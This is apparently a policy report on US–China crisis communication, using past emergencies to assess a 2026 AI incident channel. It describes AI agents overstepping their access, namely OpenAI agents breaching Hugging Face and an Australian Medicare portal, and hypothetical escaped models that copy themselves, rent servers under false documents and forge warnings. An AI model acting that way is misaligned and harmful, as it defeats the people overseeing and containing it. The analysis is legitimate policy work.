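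A test site in a desert is also easier to recognise than an AI running in an ordinary data centre. The United States needed only a few days to confirm the Soviet warning because it knew where to look and what a test shaft looked like. If China reported that software was behaving strangely, American investigators might find the right data centre and still be unable to tell whether any system there was out of control.

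South Africa's government depended on foreign nuclear suppliers and could be held to a promise, at least about testing. A rogue AI would have no government for diplomats to deal with. Washington and Beijing could, however, pressure a government that had accepted an AI's offer and given it machines. Together they could cut off that government's supply of chips and much of its trade, which is a stronger threat than either could make alone. But the government might do what South Africa did, and clear the site being watched while carrying on elsewhere. South African engineers had to take down a tower and bury equipment, whereas an AI's hosts could copy it to another data centre before inspectors arrived.

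## How the US and China have handled earlier emergencies

The American and Chinese presidents have had a secure telephone link since 1998. The two defence ministries added their own in 2008, and officials later set up others for space and cybercrime. American officials expected these lines to work much like the one to Moscow, but in several of the worst crises since then, Beijing did not answer. The two governments have worked together better against disease, at least when the outbreak began in another country.

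### The collision of April 2001

On 1 April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The fighter crashed and its pilot died. The damaged American plane landed at a naval airfield on Hainan, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001).

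The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, immediately asked for a meeting at the foreign ministry. In ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), the American diplomat Darryl Johnson recalls that no senior Chinese official seemed to be available. He later heard that most of the leaders had left town to plant trees. The ministry received Prueher at 7 p.m., about ten hours after the collision, though several accounts say twelve. By then Chinese officials had settled on the account that the American plane had hit the fighter. Prueher, a former naval aviator, replied that the slower American plane could not have overtaken the faster fighter.

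The Chinese foreign ministry promised that American officials could see the crew the next day, but the military made them wait until late on 3 April. Johnson concluded that the ministry's promises did not necessarily bind the armed forces. He also remembers the talks nearly stopping when President Jiang Zemin left for Latin America and reviving around 9 April, when he thinks Jiang came back. But Jiang had not planned to return until 17 April, and the Congressional Research Service places the apparent turning point on 4 April, when the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, wrote to a Chinese vice premier travelling with Jiang. Jiang's absence may therefore have mattered less than Johnson thought.

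Accounts also differ on whether the presidential hotline was used. Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organization, found that neither side used it. In The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*, Michael Green, a former White House adviser on Asia, says President George W. Bush tried 12 times to reach Jiang. Both could be right if Bush's staff tried to arrange the calls through other channels.

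The crew went home after Prueher signed a letter that his embassy had negotiated line by line with the Chinese. It said the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without verbal clearance, but it did not apologise for the collision. Neither government insisted on settling who had caused it. Two governments facing a rogue AI could also leave the question of fault until later, but 11 days would be too long to spend on the wording, because an AI that doubled its copies every six hours would have more than tripled them in the time it took Prueher to get a meeting.

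### Which calls Beijing answered

In early 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. China called it a civilian airship, while American officials said it was spying. *A Crisis in Communication*, a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, describes how American diplomats at first got no reply to their questions and then received information slowly. The US shot the balloon down on 4 February. The Pentagon immediately requested a call between the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, and China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, but China declined.

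The Chinese defence ministry explained its refusal several days later. According to Radio Free Asia's *China’s defense minister snubs US counterpart over balloon shooting*, a spokesman said the United States had seriously violated international practice by using force against a civilian airship and had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for talks. American officials had thought the defence link existed for this kind of event.

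The refusal fits a longer record, which Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, review along with the exceptions.

| Year | Event | What happened to the call |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | India tests nuclear weapons | President Bill Clinton uses the new hotline to ask Jiang to discourage Pakistan from testing |
| 1999 | American aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | Jiang accepts a call from Clinton about a week later |
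| 2016 | A Chinese ship seizes an American underwater drone | The ship acknowledges American radio messages, then ignores them |
| 2020 | Beijing fears an American attack before the US election | Chinese officers take the calls and welcome the reassurance |
| 2021 | A crowd attacks the US Capitol | The two countries' top generals talk for more than an hour |
| 2022 | The speaker of the US House of Representatives visits Taiwan | American defence leaders cannot reach their counterparts |
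| 2023 | The US shoots down the balloon | China's defence minister declines |

Chinese leaders tended to answer calls when they were worried about what the United States might do next and wanted information, but not when they thought Washington had already wronged them. The list is short and mostly covers calls that Americans tried to make, so it provides little evidence about when Beijing would call first.

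Freeman and McFarland report that Chinese leaders regard hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders". In this view, hotlines encourage American ships and aircraft to keep operating near China by making it safer to do so. Answering a call may look like accepting those operations. Crisis Group adds that Chinese officials might see making the first call as an admission of responsibility. Chinese military writers also treat crises as chances to gain an advantage, and Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, argued that Beijing uses hotlines to manipulate crises instead of solving them.

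A more mundane explanation is that Chinese officials are not allowed to improvise. Until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days, nobody below them can say anything useful to American officials. The defence link suits this system because the side that wants a call is supposed to request it 48 hours ahead, and the other side has 24 hours to answer the request.

Washington has also let protocol delay talks. In 2021 Beijing proposed that the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, speak to China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, but Washington insisted on a general who ranked above Wei. The two defence chiefs then had no contact until April 2022.

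Chinese experts told Crisis Group that Beijing would answer the phone in a "real crisis". The calls of 2020 and 2021 partly support this, and a rogue AI that frightened China's leaders might well count as such a crisis. The objection about speeders would also be weaker, since a warning about an escaped AI would not endorse American patrols. But Beijing could still complain that American AI companies might take more risks if they could count on Chinese help after an accident. Chinese officials would also still need to wait for the leadership, as they would on any subject.

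### SARS, and cooperation that came afterwards

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) appeared in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. The provincial government announced 305 cases of pneumonia on 11 February 2003, after rumours had frightened the public, but national leaders did not openly acknowledge the outbreak until the end of March, when it had already reached several other countries. *China's Health System Reform and Global Health Strategy* (Bouey, 2020), testimony to a US congressional commission, puts the delay at about four months. SARS infected more than 8,000 people and killed 774.

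China dismissed or penalised more than 1,000 officials and then asked foreigners for help. It spent $850 million rebuilding its Center for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which it modelled on the US agency of the same name. From 2004 the US CDC helped China's influenza centre expand its monitoring, and by 2014 the centre had a network of 408 laboratories and 554 hospitals. *China and US cooperate in new emerging and re-emerging contagious diseases* (2014), a report of a joint meeting by China's National Health Commission, credits the partnership with work on three kinds of influenza and on Ebola.

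The embarrassment of SARS led to more openness, but only after the disease had gone. If a rogue AI had spread as widely as SARS did, the two governments might not have time to learn to be more open.

### Ebola in West Africa

The 2014 Ebola epidemic began in Guinea and spread to Liberia and Sierra Leone. Gayle Smith, who helped run the American response from the White House, writes in *How Foes Can Defeat a Common Enemy* that President Barack Obama wanted Chinese help because it could end the epidemic sooner, whatever the state of relations with Beijing. Mobile laboratories were the most urgent need, so that sick people in the countryside would not travel to crowded cities for a test.

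In September both countries backed a UN Security Council resolution that called the epidemic a threat to peace and security. Smith then showed the Chinese ambassador, Cui Tiankai, a graph of how cases would rise without a bigger response, and told him that only the US and China were big enough to slow that rise. Two months later, Cui brought her a photograph of American soldiers unloading mobile laboratories from Chinese aircraft.

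China had apparently begun to expand its Ebola response before Smith met Cui. *How did the Chinese medical team help Africa fight Ebola?* (2015), from China's National Health Commission, dates the departure of a 59-member laboratory team for Sierra Leone to 16 September. American and Chinese staff later worked together in that laboratory, and the US health secretary praised their partnership in remarks reported by NIH's Fogarty International Center.

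American and Chinese soldiers attended the same planning meetings but did not coordinate their work in the field, and China gave far less than the United States. China also had its own reasons to help, because thousands of Chinese people worked in West Africa, Chinese companies had invested there, and the Chinese government wanted recognition as a responsible power.

Smith thinks viruses are easier to deal with than other international threats because scientists can measure them. Cui and Smith could look at the same graph and agree on what it meant. They also had no reason to argue about fault, because the epidemic had not started in either country. An AI that escaped from a Chinese or American laboratory would be harder to measure, and the two countries would be more likely to argue about whose fault it was.

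### COVID-19 from the first warnings

Before a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan, the United States withdrew many of the people who might have heard about it early. *Under Donald Trump, key CDC US staff in China fell to 0* (Greenberg, 2020) reports that the US CDC's staff in China fell from 47 to 14 during 2019, and that the number of Americans working there on new infectious diseases fell from four to none. *Trump Administration Eliminated CDC Position Intended To Detect Disease Outbreaks In China* (KFF Health News, 2020) reports that an American epidemiologist who trained Chinese disease investigators left amid a trade dispute after learning that her post would end.

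The trade dispute was not the only reason for the cuts, and may not have been the main one. *U.S. slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak* (Taylor, 2020) describes a wider withdrawal of American health and science staff from China. Congress had also funded much of the work on new diseases with emergency Ebola money, which ran out in 2019. A former head of the US CDC told Greenberg that the missing staff might have sent an earlier warning, but nobody can be sure.

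The dates up to February in the following table come from the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 December 2019 | A genomics company tells a Wuhan hospital that a patient has a new coronavirus |
| 30 December | Wuhan's health commission sends urgent notices to hospitals, and somebody leaks them within minutes |
| 31 December | The WHO learns of the outbreak from an American website for disease reports; Wuhan announces 27 cases |
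| 3 January 2020 | Gao Fu, the head of China's CDC, tells his American counterpart, Robert Redfield, about the outbreak |
| 4 and 6 January | The United States offers to send experts |
| 11 January | Scientists in Shanghai publish the virus's genome |
| 20 January | China confirms that the virus passes from person to person |
| 23 January | China closes off Wuhan |
| 31 January | President Trump bars most foreigners who have recently been in mainland China |
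| 16–24 February | Two American government scientists take part in a WHO mission to China |
| 6 July | The United States gives notice that it will leave the WHO |

The genome of the Covid-19 virus came out later than it could have. A state laboratory in Wuhan had sequenced it by 2 January 2020, and a Shanghai team led by Zhang Yongzhen had done so by 5 January. Zhang's team published its sequence through an Australian colleague without waiting for the government, and other Chinese laboratories released their own sequences later that day. The next day, the Shanghai authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification", though they did not say whether this was a punishment. The American company Moderna used the genome to design a vaccine within days of its release.

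Outside experts had little access. WHO staff briefly visited Wuhan on 20 and 21 January, but no team from the US CDC went to China that month, despite a third American offer on 27 January. Neither government has disclosed how Gao answered the first offer. In late April, the US State Department was still complaining that China had not shared samples of the virus.

At first, neither government blamed the other for Covid-19. In January 2020 Trump publicly thanked China for its efforts and transparency. By mid-March the virus was spreading quickly in America. Trump was calling it the "Chinese virus", and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman had suggested that the US Army might have brought it to Wuhan. Trump also accused the WHO of helping China to mislead the world, and began withdrawing the United States from the organization. Joe Biden cancelled the withdrawal before it took effect, but Trump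 ordered it again in 2025, and the United States left in January 2026.

### Rivalry, secrecy or confusion?

Rivalry does not explain the early silence well, because officials in Wuhan kept information from their own citizens and, to some extent, from Beijing. Police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned his former classmates about the disease, the same day Gao spoke to Redfield. The city's health commission issued no updates during a political meeting from 6 to 10 January and reported no new cases during a provincial meeting the following week. According to Bouey, China's CDC later found that Wuhan had had 104 cases in December, nearly four times as many as the city announced.

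The comparison with SARS also suggests that rivalry was not the main cause of China's secrecy. China's relations with the United States were much better in 2003 than in 2020, yet Bouey puts the delay at four months for SARS and three weeks for COVID-19. If rivalry had been the main cause, the second delay should have been longer. China had built better reporting systems in the meantime, so the shorter delay does not prove that rivalry made no difference, but the SARS delay shows that secrecy could occur without it.

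Weak institutions made China's early handling of COVID-19 worse. China's CDC could advise the government but could not announce an outbreak, and its budget had fallen from $157.5 million in 2015 to $40 million in 2019. Hospitals were supposed to report unexplained pneumonia to a national system that China built after SARS, but the CDC's director, George Gao, reportedly heard about the outbreak from group chats. Wuhan's mayor said the law had prevented him from releasing information without permission from above. National officials had also restricted publication, so local officials were not solely to blame.

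Some of the confusion was honest, but it is hard to separate from the secrecy because each made the other worse. The first two teams of experts from Beijing found no spread between people, but they counted only patients with a link to one seafood market. This excluded anyone without such a link who had caught the disease from a relative, and it made the market look like the source of every case. The local authorities had also concealed infections among medical staff, which would have been strong evidence that the disease was contagious.

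Better information also did not guarantee a good response. The United States knew by 20 January that the virus was contagious, but it lost much of February for reasons that had little to do with Chinese secrecy, partly because the US CDC sent out faulty test kits.

Rivalry probably did more damage later. The tension made it harder for Beijing to let in American investigators and easier for politicians in both countries to blame the other country for their own mistakes. It also helped turn the WHO, where the two countries might have worked together, into another source of conflict.

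Some cooperation survived. Gao and Redfield spoke again on 8 January, and China says it briefed the US government 30 times by 3 February. Chinese researchers published many papers in English-language journals. In autumn 2020, when relations were very bad, American officers could still use the defence link to assure Beijing that no attack was coming. Unofficial meetings between experts and retired officers had helped by conveying China's fears to the Pentagon.

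### An AI accident that embarrasses a government

If an AI escaped from a Chinese laboratory, the central government might learn of it late and from officials who wanted to play down the problem, as it did with the new coronavirus. Fear of lawsuits or a falling share price could lead an American company to delay or play down its own report to the US government. Neither government could use a direct line to warn the other about an escape it did not yet know about.

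Suppose a laboratory has a 50% chance of promptly telling local officials about an escape, the officials have an 80% chance of promptly telling the national leadership, and the leadership has an 80% chance of promptly telling its rival. The rival then gets a prompt warning 32% of the time. A hotline that always worked would raise this to 40%, while getting laboratories to always report would raise it to 64%, even with the hotline unchanged.

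The rival country could also try to learn about the accident without waiting for a call. The American specialists who left Beijing in 2019 had colleagues in Chinese health agencies and might have heard rumours from them. Technical staff who worked regularly with the other country's AI safety researchers could pick up early news in the same way, though each government would suspect them of spying. They might also be among the first to lose their posts in a trade dispute.

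Once a government had admitted an escape, the most useful thing it could share might be a description of the AI's files and network traffic, so that others could search for copies. This would be similar to sharing the coronavirus genome, which Zhang's team could publish without saying who was at fault and which laboratories everywhere could use immediately. But details of a leading AI model would be more sensitive, because they might help a rival build a similar one or an attacker misuse it. Governments would have to decide in advance what could safely be published, and protect the people who published it.

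The first message would also need to be explicit. Crisis Group describes an exercise in which American and Chinese experts worked through a scenario where China shot down an American plane during a military drill. The Chinese team knew it was an accident but assumed the Americans knew too, and did not mention it until the Americans asked. The Americans had taken the lack of detail as a sign that China was hiding something and wondered whether it had fired on purpose.

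Saying that an attack was an accident may not be enough either. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, killing three Chinese journalists, the United States apologised, blamed faulty targeting information and paid compensation. Two years later, when the Chinese diplomat He Yafei met Darryl Johnson to discuss the crew on Hainan, he brought up the bombing as something that had also been "said to be" an accident. If an American AI damaged Chinese networks, Chinese officials would probably remember Belgrade when Washington told them that nobody had ordered the attack.

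## The AI incident channel the US and China agreed on in 2026

In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for AI incidents. Of all the agreements between their governments, it comes closest to preparing for a rogue AI. Two months later, it was still unclear whether anyone had set it up, and the two governments had published very little about how it would work.

### From nuclear weapons to AI incidents

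American and Chinese diplomats held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. China used the meeting partly to protest against American technology restrictions, and no second round followed while Joe Biden was president. But when Biden met Xi in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Lima statement addressed governments putting AI in charge of weapons, not AI escaping their control. It provided for no inspections, so each leader had to rely on the other's word. It would still help a little against a rogue AI, because if neither country lets software launch missiles, the AI would have to deceive or coerce the people who can launch them.

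Talks resumed under Trump, who visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 and agreed with Xi to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. Fudan University (2026) judged that the visit had helped make the two powers' discussion of AI more pragmatic. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes the promise of the new channels as uncertain. By July the two governments were planning a first round for September, before Xi's return visit, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

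That round took place in New York on 20 September. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng for eight hours at the headquarters of the bank JPMorgan, according to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the talks left out chip export controls and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. Beijing accepted it within a week.

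Huxiu attributes the channel to the false intelligence report that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September, two days before the New York talks. But the two governments had been planning to discuss AI since May, and neither has linked the channel to the episode. The news may have made Bessent's proposal easier to accept, though the timing alone is weak evidence that it did.

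The proposal came from Washington, which is a little surprising because the United States is ahead in AI. Perhaps the United States had more to explain, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face and into Australian government servers were OpenAI's. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that many Chinese commentators instead thought Washington wanted talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

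### Two versions of one agreement

The White House published its account of the Washington summit late on 25 September, and China published its own the next day. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the American text, and *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the Chinese text in English.

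| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | Artificial intelligence (AI) |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident line | A channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI incidents |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

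"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. According to the White House, both leaders agreed to use it, but the term does not appear in the Chinese text. Researchers use the term more narrowly, and by their definition an "SI incident" would exclude almost anything that could happen today, including the escape of an ordinary coding agent. Nothing suggests that Washington intends the narrower meaning, but a government embarrassed by an accident might use the ambiguity to avoid reporting it.

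The difference over dates is small but could matter, because a meeting in October would have satisfied the American text but not the Chinese one.

China's announcement also mentions a separate plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. An attack by a rogue AI might look like an AI incident to one ministry and a military attack to another. The governments would then need to use both the AI incident channel and the military one, and to give the same account on each.

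### Whether the November round took place

After the New York talks, Bessent said that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in November. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reported that the plans included an emergency hotline and that out-of-control agents were among the main risks under discussion. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the coming summit to advance the dialogue and wanted the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

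Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's security risks, and Trump named super intelligence as an area for cooperation, along with farm products and energy. They agreed to draw up an action plan for US–China relations as a whole. Xinhua's report mentions neither a round of the AI dialogue nor the incident channel.

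The next day, Bessent also told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. Xinhua's report contains only a general remark by Xi that AI should always remain under human control, so the more specific promise rests on Bessent's account.

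On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as set for November. None of these accounts confirms that the dialogue took place or that the channel works. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the two governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

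### What counts as an incident, and who would answer

Bessent has said that each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. Public statements do not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found that it was also unclear which incidents would qualify.

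The United States originally proposed alerts about incidents that threaten national security. According to Huxiu, the main disagreement is over who decides whether an incident meets this threshold. China wants an equal say in setting it.

A low threshold would produce many warnings. Huxiu reports that CLTR, a British research organisation, had counted 1,664 cases of AI acting out of control by August 2026, including 306 in July, or about ten a day. Staff who received them all would soon stop reading them carefully. But a threshold that covered only confirmed threats to national security would leave out the odd early signs that are most useful to a rival. If the two governments had passed on one case in a hundred, they would have exchanged about three in July, which seems manageable and would have given both teams some practice.

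Bessent leads for the United States, but Huxiu found no Chinese body that had clearly taken responsibility for the channel. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying the September talks were the first on AI under the two countries' economic and trade mechanism. It helps that the trade officials know each other, since the talks were their eighth round of consultations. But they don't run networks or investigate break-ins, so they would have to find the people who do while the AI was spreading. A quarrel over tariffs might also interrupt their work on AI.

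Beijing has left American calls unanswered in several past crises, so the two governments would need to agree who must answer and how soon. The 48 hours' notice required for calls on the defence link would be far too long for an AI incident.

Unlike the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, the September texts do not require either country to contain an accident. Neither government has publicly promised to shut down an escaped model or to help the other find copies of it.

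### An American model on servers in China

Suppose a hosting company in China notices that a customer's machines are running what appears to be an American laboratory's newest model. The customer's documents are false, and the model is renting more machines.

As Bessent describes the channel, each country warns the other about its own models. In this case the United States would owe the warning, but the laboratory may not know that a copy is missing. China knows, but it would not have to warn the United States because the model isn't its own. The channel would not clearly cover this case unless the two governments also agree to report things they merely notice, as the 1971 agreement requires in some cases.

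Beijing would first have to decide whether the model had copied itself, had been stolen and run by thieves, or was not American at all. Some developers train models on another model's answers, a practice called distillation, and the resulting model can sound very like the original and even give the original's name as its own. Earlier in September 2026, three American agencies had accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation, according to Huxiu. A Chinese official who reported finding an American model could therefore expect Washington to ask first how China had got it.

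The report might expose other secrets too. If the servers contained restricted American chips, China would reveal where some of them were. It would also give up a chance to study a leading rival's model in private.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much these downsides of reporting could matter. Suppose Beijing gains 4 points by quietly studying the model if it is only a stolen copy, but loses 40 if the model has escaped and keeps spreading. Reporting stops the spread but loses Beijing 6 points in either case. Beijing then does better to report only if it thinks the chance of an escape is above about 23%. If Washington had promised not to use such reports to enforce its chip rules, and this cut the loss from reporting to 2 points, the threshold would fall to about 14%.

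Checking the report could be fairly quick if someone had copied the model exactly. Software can reduce a file of any size to a short fingerprint, which changes if the file does. China could send the copy's fingerprint, and the American laboratory could compare it with the original's without either side handing over the model. The comparison would fail if someone had compressed or retrained the copy. The laboratory would then have to question the copy directly, which would require China to let American engineers connect to the servers.

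A match would show whose model it was, but not whether it had escaped or been stolen. To find that out, investigators would need the servers' records, and the two sides might disagree about how to preserve them. American engineers might want China to isolate the machines but leave them running, so they could see what the model was doing. Chinese officials might prefer to cut the power at once. Both choices are reasonable, so it would be better to start discussing them before an emergency.

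Even after a shutdown, the US could not be sure that China had deleted every copy of the model, and China could not be sure that the US had fully disclosed what the model could do.

### Keeping the American lead

Washington has been negotiating the channel while trying to stay ahead of China and avoid new rules for its own companies. On the morning of the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts this with Xi's call, hours later, to keep AI under human control. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supported the dialogue but warned against letting it move towards global governance. In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

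Trump could reject global AI rules and still maintain the channel with China. His reluctance to regulate AI at home is more of a problem, because the US government can warn China only about incidents it knows about. A 2025 California law required large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger, but those reports were to go to the state government, which has no incident channel with China.

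Bessent has argued for the American lead in AI more often than for the channel. In June he said the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Less than two weeks before the New York talks, he said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

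Bessent sees these positions as consistent. In the June speech, which Guancha's *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026) reported with some scorn, he argued that China was willing to discuss AI only because the United States was ahead. If so, Beijing should lose interest as it catches up. Huxiu thinks China has nearly caught up, citing a popular ranking in which users would prefer the best American model to the best Chinese one only about 55% of the time. That ranking measures which answers people like and may miss large differences in difficult work. Still, people who believe China has almost closed the gap are asking for a more detailed agreement, which is not what we would expect if Bessent were right.

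The US Commerce Department announced new chip restrictions on 16 November, and they took effect on 19 November, the day the leaders met in Shenzhen. Chinese companies had been renting advanced American chips in data centres outside China, which let them use hardware they could not import. Chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies now need a licence, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely.

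The rule might help a little in finding a rogue AI, since data centre operators that need licences have a reason to learn who their customers are. But it also encourages Chinese companies to move to domestic chips in places that no American can see. And it fits a suspicion Asia Times reported in July, that Washington would tighten its controls whatever it said about cooperation. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, found that the leaders were visibly friendly but had not resolved their disputes over chips.

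After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The break-in at Hugging Face complicates this view. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that his team had tried to use closed American models against OpenAI's agents, but the models' safeguards blocked the attempt, so the team used an open Chinese model instead. Delangue's company depends on open models, so he had an interest in telling this story, but his account suggests that defenders may need tools from both countries.

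### What Chinese officials and scholars want

Chinese officials' public statements are mostly general. After the Beijing summit, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two AI powers should work together on developing and governing the technology. Xi has repeated that AI must stay under human control, without explaining what that would require of a Chinese laboratory.

The clearest description of Chinese aims comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. A person close to the Chinese negotiating team told it that time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to discuss specific problems in November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* argues that the two countries should first agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control.

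Yuyuan Tantian then calls for rules on which incidents a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it fails to report. This is more demanding than anything Bessent has proposed in public. It is hard to see who would penalize either government, and the Cold War agreements had no penalties. But even without them, a deadline would let each side see whether the other had kept its promise. Yuyuan Tantian also argues that smaller incidents should be reported because nobody can learn how the danger develops without a record of past cases.

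Its remaining aim is to give more countries a say. In July, China launched an AI cooperation organisation with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Kratsios's warning about global governance suggests that Washington will resist this aim. The two governments would not need to agree on whether more countries should have a say to run a narrower incident line.

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing for Caixin, welcomes the channel as a first step but points out that it works only after something has gone wrong. Abiri thinks the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. The September talks could hardly have gone that far, given Trump's position on new rules.

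### Whether the channel matters

In ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, says the September agreements could make stable relations more durable than friendship between two leaders would, through working-level talks and crisis mechanisms. This is a fair point, because the relationship currently depends a good deal on Trump's warmth towards Xi, but it assumes that the mechanisms are given staff and procedures.

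Sarah Kreps of Cornell University is more doubtful. She told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also want to use AI to compete, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Other analysts in the article expected only modest steps for now but thought these might lead to closer diplomacy later.

Kreps's doubt is strongest about shutdowns, while Wang's hope is more plausible for warnings. Giving a warning demands less of a country than switching off its data centres, so a channel could work well for years without showing that either country would agree to a shutdown.

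The day before the September summit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested to the UN Security Council that countries begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify each other's promises, and then create a global alert system. The US and China have started with alerts, which is quicker, but for now each would have to judge the other's warnings without any agreed way to check them.

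### Two disclosures by American companies

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

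Australia is an American ally and is not racing the United States to build advanced AI, so rivalry does not explain the delay of roughly three months. The delay shows that news of an incident can take months to get from a company to the affected government. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, OpenAI would have had further reasons to hesitate, since Beijing might have accused it of spying and Washington might have objected to the company sharing technical details with China. The incident channel is supposed to solve the second problem by letting Washington send the warning, but OpenAI would have to tell Washington first.

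While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before announcing the discovery on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They named no algorithms and kept their methods secret, but said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. The United States had also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

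It is unclear whether Washington told Beijing anything in private. Chinese officials could have guessed that something was wrong on 2 December, when the US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer encryption. They could also read the companies' public statement on 5 December. But China uses some encryption standards of its own, and the statement named no algorithms, so Chinese officials would have had to guess whether those standards were affected.

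Washington had an obvious reason to be cautious, since an early warning to Beijing might have helped Chinese intelligence exploit the weakness in widely used encryption before American networks were ready. No AI had escaped, so the discovery may not count as an incident under any definition the two governments eventually adopt. But if one of those models did escape, a government trying to contain it would need to know that the model could find such weaknesses.

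The incident channel would depend on encryption to show who sent a message, so an escaped AI that could break that encryption might be able to forge warnings.
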